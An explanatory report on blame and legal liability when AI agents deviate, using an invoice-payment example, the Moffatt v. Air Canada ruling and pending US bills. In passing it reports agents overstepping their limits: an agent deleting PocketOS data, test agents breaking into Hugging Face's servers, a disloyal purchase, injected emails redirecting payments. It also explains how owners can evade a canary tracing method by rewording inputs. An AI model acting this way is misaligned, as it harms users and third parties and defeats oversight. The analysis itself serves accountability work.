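The gap argument fits prompt injection worst, because the attacker planned the theft and had considerable control over it. The firm may never find the attacker, but that is a separate problem from whether anyone is to blame. The handbook chapter compares it to stepping in chewing gum, where whoever dropped the gum is to blame even if the person who stepped in it never learns who that was. The service may share the blame, since experts have warned for years that models can follow injected commands.

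Hallucination also gives a provider little basis for claiming it lacked control if its service didn't even block payments to unknown accounts, because everyone who builds agents knows that models make things up.

The argument is strongest for misalignment. The developer didn't want the behavior and may be unable to find its origin, as Anthropic was with Mythos 5. Still, only the developer chose what to reward and test. It is to blame if it made those choices carelessly, but perhaps nobody is to blame if it made them with care.

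Baum and colleagues reach similar results. In their account, the person in charge of the agent is open to blame if the rules or the reviews were negligent, and the provider must answer if the rules were reasonable but the system failed to follow them. But they consider only a single person supervising agents, whereas the invoice agent has three principals, each of whom can blame the other two.

### Many contributors

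The PocketOS deletion did so much harm only because the agent's attempt ($M$), the broad token ($T$) and the missing delay ($D$) came together:

$$\text{harm} = M \land T \land D,$$

where $\land$ means "and". Kiener calls this joint causation, and everyone involved can truthfully say that their own part would have been harmless by itself. He gives the example of a self-driving car whose software speeds up when it mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather, and whose owner has fitted tyres with poor grip. The car crashes only because of both.

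The opposite arrangement is just as awkward. An injected command ($E$) and a trained habit of clearing invoices ($H$) may each be enough to make the agent skip the check on bank details:

$$\text{harm} = E \lor H,$$

where $\lor$ means "or". Now the attacker and the developer can each say that the money would have gone astray without them. Kiener holds both fully responsible if both causes were at work. If the habit was only a backup that never came into play, the developer isn't answerable for this payment. An investigator may be unable to tell which of these happened.

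Philosophers call the wider difficulty the problem of many hands. The handbook chapter describes the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the design was unstable. Many people were responsible, but it was very hard to work out how responsible each one was. The same is true of most agent failures, so this problem is more common than the responsibility gap.

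Kiener's solution is that each culprit can be answerable for the whole loss, because a second culprit doesn't reduce the first one's responsibility. He allows that a larger contribution may create a stronger duty to answer, though the size of a contribution depends on one's theory of causation.

Ordinary people seem to divide blame, so that giving more to one party leaves less for another. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about a user who asked an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated blame from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78 and the user 45. When the researchers added a developer who had skipped the security tests, the user's rating fell and the AI's barely changed.

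In another version, they described the AI as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans. Blame for the user dropped from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. The participants were British and American volunteers judging an invented story, so the results may not apply to juries or employers. But if the effect is real, a company could change how guilty its customers look just by showing its product in more or less detail.

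### Who holds the evidence

The people who could settle these questions often have an interest in the answer. The AI company holds the training records, the bookkeeping service holds the harness code and standing instructions, and each looks better if the other was at fault for the loss. In the PocketOS dispute, neither side published the agent's log. OpenAI and Anthropic have been fairly open about their own incidents, but outsiders still depend on what the companies chose to publish.

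Outsiders may not know whom to ask about an agent's actions. The person who lost first place on the gym's waiting list had no way to tell whose agent had cancelled the reservation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) notes that Hugging Face detected and contained the July break-in but did not learn from the traffic that OpenAI's agents were behind it. That became clear only when the two companies connected their investigations.

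The evidence is split in such cases. The victim sees what the agent did but not which account it ran on. The vendor, the company that hosts the model, has logs for every account but doesn't know which of its many sessions did the damage. Chocron and colleagues propose to connect the two with a "canary", a distinctive signal that the agent picks up and carries into the vendor's logs:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
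2. The authority puts the canary where the agent will read it, for example a made-up reference code in a reply to the agent's message.
3. It notes the time and asks vendors to search their logs for the canary within a narrow window.
4. A vendor that finds matching sessions can warn or suspend the account, or give the authority a ranked list of candidates.

A code works well if the agent's owner isn't trying to hide. In the tests, the search recovered every code planted in a conversation. But an owner who expects this can have software reword everything before the model sees it, which destroys the code. For such owners, the authority uses features of meaning instead, such as a caller's mood combined with a particular topic and way of speaking. It secretly picks several features from a long list, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them. These are the results with five hidden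 features, of which a match needed three in conversations and four elsewhere:

| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after the owner targeted the listed features | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

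The last column matters most for assigning blame. If 10,000 innocent conversations were running in the time window, an error rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches alongside the real one. With nine features and a threshold of six, the rate falls to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but the search then finds only 79% of marked conversations. The search therefore gives investigators a shortlist, and a match alone is not enough evidence to suspend an account. The web and hacking figures may also overstate the detector's accuracy, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave it more data to analyze.

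The method doesn't cover agents whose owners run the model on their own computers. It is also easiest to use while the agent is still active. After a single bad payment, an investigator could use it only if the agent had already read something distinctive enough to search for. The method also depends on the vendor's honesty, which is harder to rely on when the agent belongs to the vendor, as it did in the Hugging Face case.

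Even a correct match identifies only an account, which may not belong to the person who set the task. In the invoice agent's case, the AI company would find the bookkeeping service's account, and the service would then have to work out which customer was involved. If an injected email had redirected the agent, that customer may also be a victim.

### Blaming the nearest person

When responsibility is hard to assign, people may blame whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

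At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator for the water level in the steam generator tank, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also tolerated a faulty pipe for weeks. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was switched off.

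Elish claims that the operators received attention out of proportion to their control, not that they did nothing wrong. She expects crumple zones mainly right after a well-publicised accident. They are also more likely when the operator knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of noticing the fault, and by the time the story came out, investigators had traced it to the manufacturer.

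An employee who approves an agent's payments is in a similar position to those operators. Suppose the agent has made up an account number, and the approval request shows only the supplier's name and "€4,200". Both match the invoice, so the employee clicks "approve". The log records that a person authorised the payment, and the bookkeeping service can say that the final decision was the customer's. Yet the employee had no real chance to catch the error, because the request didn't show the account number.

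It is fair to blame the employee only if a careful person who saw the same request would have refused it. Otherwise, the blame belongs to whoever designed the request. The employee may still owe colleagues an explanation in Kiener's sense, but the firm shouldn't treat that explanation as an admission of fault.

The employee has a weaker excuse if they approved the request despite a warning that the account was new. The design of the approval request still matters, because most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a clearly dangerous command through. A company that relies on such approvals should expect most people to miss the warning too.

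## How the law assigns liability when an agent deviates

If the agent pays €4,200 to a stranger, the firm still owes the supplier, because paying the wrong person doesn't settle a bill. The firm bears the loss unless it can make someone else pay. Few laws mention AI agents, so it would have to fit its claim into rules that judges and legislators made for employees, products, contracts and hackers:

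| Legal route | What the claimant must show | Where agents strain it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law | Someone acting for another did wrong in the course of the job | Any source, because software has no legal duties to breach |
| Negligence | Carelessness caused a foreseeable loss | Prompt injection, because a criminal intervenes; misalignment, because the habit may have been hard to foresee |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | Hallucination, because every model makes things up |
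| Contract | Someone broke a promise, or a mistake made the deal invalid | Tool-calling errors, because a wrong order looks valid to the seller |
| Computer-crime law | A person meant to get into a computer without permission | Misalignment, because nobody may have meant it |

### Agency law and the missing wrongdoer

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai compare AI agents with human agents, who agree to act under a principal's control. A human agent's authority covers the principal's instructions and whatever else the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Suppose a principal allows $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day. The agent may choose a $95 courier over a $75 one that seems less reliable. An agent who spends $150 exceeds that authority and personally owes the extra $50.

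These rules work well when instructions are unclear, because they let an agent fill gaps sensibly. But they limit how far the agent can go by making a human agent pay for going too far, and an AI agent has no money to pay with.

An employer is also vicariously liable for its employees, which means it must pay for wrongs they commit in their work, however careful it was. Gabison and Xian note that this liability depends on control, so a business that hires an independent contractor normally escapes it. A more basic problem with AI agents is that software has no legal duty to be careful, so an agent's mistake may not count as a wrong that the employer must pay for. If a clerk carelessly cancels a stranger's gym booking, the employer must pay, but it may not be liable on this basis if an AI agent cancels it.

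Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, argue that courts should hold the people and companies behind AI software to objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. They say a company should not owe the public less care because it replaced a clerk with a program. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that the law could place duties on AI agents themselves without giving them rights, and that developers should build agents that refuse to break the law.

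Either approach would supply the missing wrongful act, though a person or a company would still have to pay. Comparing the agent with a reasonable clerk works well when the agent makes up an account number, since no reasonable clerk would do that. The comparison helps less when the agent obeys a command in hidden text, which a clerk could not have seen.

Gabison and Xian describe a more direct route to liability. A principal can be liable for negligent selection, which means choosing an agent without reasonable checks, or for negligent supervision, which means failing to monitor it. Both are the principal's own faults, so the claimant doesn't need to show that the software did anything wrong. A company that lets an agent keep cancelling bookings after several complaints would be a clear case of negligent supervision. When one AI agent hands parts of a job to others, Gabison and Xian expect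 courts to treat a bad choice of those agents as a failure of supervision.

Riedl and Desai call an agent that exceeds its user's wishes an "errant tool", and one that helps a malicious user do harm a "bad tool". They thought agents with harmless tasks were increasingly unlikely to carry out plans that overtly hurt anyone, because alignment training makes models better at inferring what users want. The gym cancellation and the PocketOS deletion are counterexamples, though two cases don't show how common such plans are.

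They also describe a failure of loyalty. A user asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 but buys it for $450 from a seller that has a deal with the company running the agent. This follows the instruction, but a human agent who did the same would have broken the duty to act only for the principal's benefit. It can happen without misalignment, prompt injection, hallucination or a faulty tool call, because the agent may be doing exactly what the company wants.

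### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known decision on a chatbot's false statement comes from a small-claims tribunal in Canada. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted bereavement fares. According to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, the chatbot suggested that he could buy a normal ticket and claim the discount after travelling. It also linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled that out. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused.

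Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted by Kelvin Low in an email discussion among legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024). The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another.

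Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed him a duty of care, its chatbot's statement was false, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision's reach is narrow, partly because the tribunal's rulings don't bind other courts. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. According to Foster & Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, the airline relied on terms in its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal a copy. Sookman (2024) regards the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

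The tribunal didn't investigate why the chatbot was wrong. A made-up rule, an outdated document or a programmer's mistake would probably have led to the same result, because the airline was responsible for everything on its site. This helps people who rely on what an agent tells them. *Moffatt* is a useful comparison if the bookkeeping service's agent reports an unpaid invoice as paid and the firm has to pay a late fee. It is less useful for the misdirected €4,200, because that loss came from a payment, not from anyone relying on a statement.

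In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued for defamation after ChatGPT made up an accusation that he had embezzled money and told it to a journalist. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong and did not believe the accusation. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI had been negligent or that he had suffered a loss. Warnings protect a developer best when a sceptical person reads the output before it is acted on, so they would be a weaker defence for an agent whose tool calls reach a bank without review.

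### Negligence and the intervening criminal

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to do so and thereby caused a foreseeable loss. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish how careful AI companies have to be. The lack of precedent matters most for misalignment, because a developer can always argue that it tested for misaligned behavior as thoroughly as anyone else did.

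When a prompt injection causes a loss, a crime comes between the careless party's mistake and the loss. Courts have traditionally excused the careless party if the crime was unforeseeable, but not if that party was supposed to guard against that kind of crime. A security company that leaves a warehouse unlocked, for example, can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. A bookkeeping service whose agent follows instructions injected through an email would now find it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. In a statement to US senators, the Institute for Law & AI nevertheless warned that existing law would do too little to deter criminal misuse of AI.

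The invoice case faces another obstacle because the firm's loss is purely financial. Courts in many countries restrict negligence claims for such losses, preferring to leave them to contracts. Negligent misrepresentation is an exception, which is why Moffatt could recover part of his fare. The firm has a contract with the bookkeeping service but probably none with the AI company, so a negligence claim against the AI company could fail before a court considers how the company trained the model.

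### Whether a model is a defective product

Product liability lets a person injured by a defective product sue its maker, even without a contract between them. This liability is often strict, meaning the maker is liable even if it took every precaution. Gabison and Xian list three kinds of defect in US law: a bad design, a manufacturing fault, and inadequate warnings or instructions. Design claims can resemble negligence claims, because courts may ask whether the maker could have used a better design.

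It is uncertain whether a model counts as a product, since software resembles both a product and a service. Gabison and Xian argue that agents become more like services as they gain autonomy, which would favour negligence rules. But in *Garcia v. Character.AI* (2025), a US federal court allowed a product liability claim to proceed over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court ruled that the app could be a product and that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

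How easily a claimant can prove a defect depends on what caused the failure. A habit of paying disputed bills could be a design defect, because the developer chose what to reward in training. Hallucination is harder, because a claimant can't point to a model that never makes anything up. The claimant could point to a better harness, such as one that rejects account numbers with no source in the context, but then the defect is in the bookkeeping service's product, not the model. A payment tool supplied without an explanation that it counts in cents is a fairly clear case of inadequate instructions.

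The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles part of this question by statute. It expressly covers software, including AI systems. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people have a right to expect. The maker of a defective component, such as the model inside an agent, can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. If a defect and an outsider's act together caused the damage, the outsider's part doesn't reduce the maker's liability, which helps victims of prompt injection.

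However, the directive would not help the invoice firm or a company in PocketOS's position. Only human beings can claim compensation under it, and they can claim for death, injury, psychological harm and damage to property or data, but not for lost money alone or for damage to data used for professional purposes. A family whose photos an agent deleted might have a claim.

In California, a law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Canadian tribunal attributed a similar argument to Air Canada. Companies can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else, including another company, was at fault.

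### Orders that nobody meant to place

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows two programs to form a binding contract even if no person knew about it. The Act also lets a person undo a mistake they made when dealing with somebody else's program, if that program gave them no chance to correct it. It has no such rule for a mistake by the buyer's own agent. If an agent orders 100 chairs instead of 10, the buyer has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which gives little help if the seller had no reason to suspect an error.

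Vague requests cause similar disputes. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The hotel has done nothing wrong, and the booking arguably matches the instruction.

A seller generally can't take advantage of a buyer's mistake it knew about, but when programs trade with each other, who knew what is hard to decide. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered automatic cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price. The court examined what the programmer of the selling software knew when writing it, found that the programmer had not known the buyers would be mistaken, and upheld the trades. This method suits a program with fixed rules, but nobody decides in advance how a language model will respond to every offer, so a court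 might have to ask what the deployer knew when it left the agent running.

Companies can also agree beforehand on who bears a loss. If the bookkeeping service promised never to pay an account that isn't on file, the firm would only have to prove that the service made such a payment, whether an injected command or a made-up number caused it. Gabison and Xian cite economic theory that favours leaving such risks to contracts, once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable when there is no contract.

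The weakness of this solution is that the larger company often writes the terms. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, complains that leading developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies, which can do little to test or fix the model.

### Computer crime without intent

Criminal law fits prompt injection fairly well, because the person who planted the command meant to steal. It fits misalignment badly, because the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had ordered a test, and nobody had told the agents to attack another firm's servers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), pointed out that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person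 did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible. The gap is clearest in criminal law, since a victim could still try to sue for negligence.

The gap matters because the Trump administration relies on existing liability law to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that liability for creators was the best way to guarantee safety. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability law may be too weak for the federal government to rely on.

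### Four proposals in Congress

Members of the US Congress have made four proposals that would fill some of these gaps. None has become law as of early December 2026, and any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the **AI Agent Accountability Act** on 1 October 2026. The bill would make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). According to a Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking, and a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

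Leading developers measure their models' hacking skills before release, so they could hardly deny knowing about them. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, the dispute would be over whether the sandbox and monitoring were reasonable. Operators would be much harder to convict, since few know in advance what their agent will do. The bill would not help the invoice firm, because paying the wrong account isn't hacking. The bill may also fail to pass. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

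Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This would help people who never chose to use an agent, such as the person who lost their place on the gym's waiting list. A firm that signed up for an agent may not count as a third party.

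**The AI LEAD Act.** Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced this bill on 29 September 2025, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* treats AI systems as products and gives a claimant four ways to hold a developer liable:

1. The developer was careless in designing the system.
2. It was careless in its instructions or warnings.
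3. The system did not match an express promise about it.
4. The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, in which case the developer is liable however careful it was.

Some of its definitions suit agents well. "Design" includes the choice of training data, testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could not argue that a behavior its model learned in training was not part of the design. Harm includes financial injury, which the European directive leaves out.

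Other parts of the bill would make it harder for claimants to win. A claimant who alleges a bad design must normally prove that a reasonable alternative existed. A developer also has no duty to warn about "open and obvious" risks, and it might argue that everyone knows models make things up. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. This probably matters little, because copies of a model are identical and one copy rarely departs from the design on its own.

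Under the bill, a deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially changes the system or intentionally misuses it. A bookkeeping service that only writes standing instructions has probably done neither, though it can still be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. But the bill also counts anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system as a developer, and an AI system can include other software. The service might therefore be the developer of the bookkeeping agent, while the AI company is the developer of the model inside it.

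It is also unclear whether the invoice firm could sue. The headings refer to "harm to business or consumer" and the definition of a claimant includes companies, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. The bill covers agents that act for users on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. It comes closest to imposing the duties of a human agent. Under the June discussion draft (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026), an AI agent must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's "directions or reasonable expectations". It must also act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Under the draft, no contract or consent form can remove these duties.

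The ban on acting at the user's expense targets disloyalty like that of the agent that bought the $450 item, although the draft refers to benefits for the agent, not for the company that runs it. The duty to follow directions and reasonable expectations applies regardless of why the agent departs from them. But the provider only has to take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and it is liable for a "pattern or practice" of violations, so one misdirected payment might not be enough. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, would enforce the duties. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority through hallucination, software error or prompt injection.

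### Who must prove what caused the harm

Suppose the AI company has deleted its log of the €4,200 payment, and the experts can offer only probabilities. They put the chance that a trained habit made the agent skip the check on bank details at 40%, the chance that an email told it to at 35%, and the chance that it made up the account number at 25%. In a US civil case, a claimant normally has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true. In symbols, the probability $P$ of the alleged cause must satisfy

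$$P > 0.5.$$

The firm's negligence claim against the developer over the trained habit fails at 40%. Its claim against the bookkeeping service for leaving the agent open to injection fails at 35%. Yet on every explanation, the agent malfunctioned. If one company had to answer for the agent whichever explanation is correct, the probabilities would add up:

$$0.40 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 1.$$

The firm would win without knowing the source. The rules differ in how close they come to this:

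| Rule | What a claimant must prove | Who probably bears the loss if the source stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A particular company's carelessness caused the loss | The claimant |
| Ordinary strict liability | A defect caused the loss | The claimant, unless the court infers a defect |
| AI LEAD Act, careless design | The incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, and had no purely outside cause | The developer |
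| EU directive, when proof is excessively difficult | A defect, or its link to the damage, is likely | The manufacturer |
| A contract that promises a result | The result did not occur | The company that made the promise |

Under strict liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness but still has to prove that a defect caused the loss. Someone who can't tell whether the model, the harness or a forged invoice was to blame may still lose. The inference in the AI LEAD Act would help because the claimant wouldn't have to identify a specific defect. An injected email wouldn't defeat the claim unless it was the only cause. The bill provides this inference for claims about careless design but doesn't mention it for strict liability, which is odd because claimants would presumably want it there too. Under the bill, it also matters whether the defect existed at the time of sale or distribution,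 which is an awkward test for an online service that is updated every few weeks.

The case for strict liability rests largely on victims' lack of access to evidence. The Future of Life Institute argues that they can't prove carelessness when only a few companies know what design and training choices were made. Proof also costs too much when the loss is small, because testing for a rare failure can take hundreds of reruns and an expert's bill could easily exceed €4,200. Gabison and Xian add that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost, which is often the provider, since users may be unable to detect or repair a defect.

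Strict liability also gives companies a reason to investigate why an agent deviated. If a developer has to pay whether or not anyone identifies the cause, finding it can't hurt the developer and may help it reduce future losses or recover part of the money from someone else. Under a negligence rule, the same investigation may produce the evidence that makes the developer liable.

Gabison and Xian note, however, that providers can't anticipate how customers will use their models and may refuse to take on risks they can't quantify. A developer that has to pay for every careless deployment may raise its prices or restrict what its model can do. Deployers would also have less reason to be careful. If the developer paid for every misdirected invoice, the bookkeeping service might not bother to block unknown accounts, even though blocking them costs far less than retraining a model.

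A fault-based rule handles that problem better, because liability depends on what each company should have done. The service would be liable for leaving out an obvious check, while a developer that had tested carefully for a habit and found none would not be liable. The rule's weakness is that the firm pays when nobody was careless, and also when somebody was but the firm can't prove it. The second outcome is common with AI failures, which often have several contributors and incomplete records.

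Legislators can set different rules for different cases. The Future of Life Institute would limit its strict rule to catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. For ordinary product claims, the institute's summary of its separate model bill says courts could hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each one's share based on its contribution. The victim could then collect the money before the companies resolve who caused the harm. The AI LEAD Act is less clear. It makes a developer and a deployer "jointly and severally liable", which usually means that each owes the whole amount, but it limits this liability to the portion each one caused.

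The law can also shift the burden of proof. Under the European directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so, though the company may rebut the presumption. A developer that kept no useful log would then risk losing because the log is missing, whereas under ordinary negligence the missing log protects it. Warner's draft would address the lack of evidence by requiring agents to keep real-time records of their actions and give them to the user on request. Those records would show which account the agent paid, but not necessarily what it had read beforehand. Without that information, a court could not tell whether the account number came from an injected command or the agent made it up.
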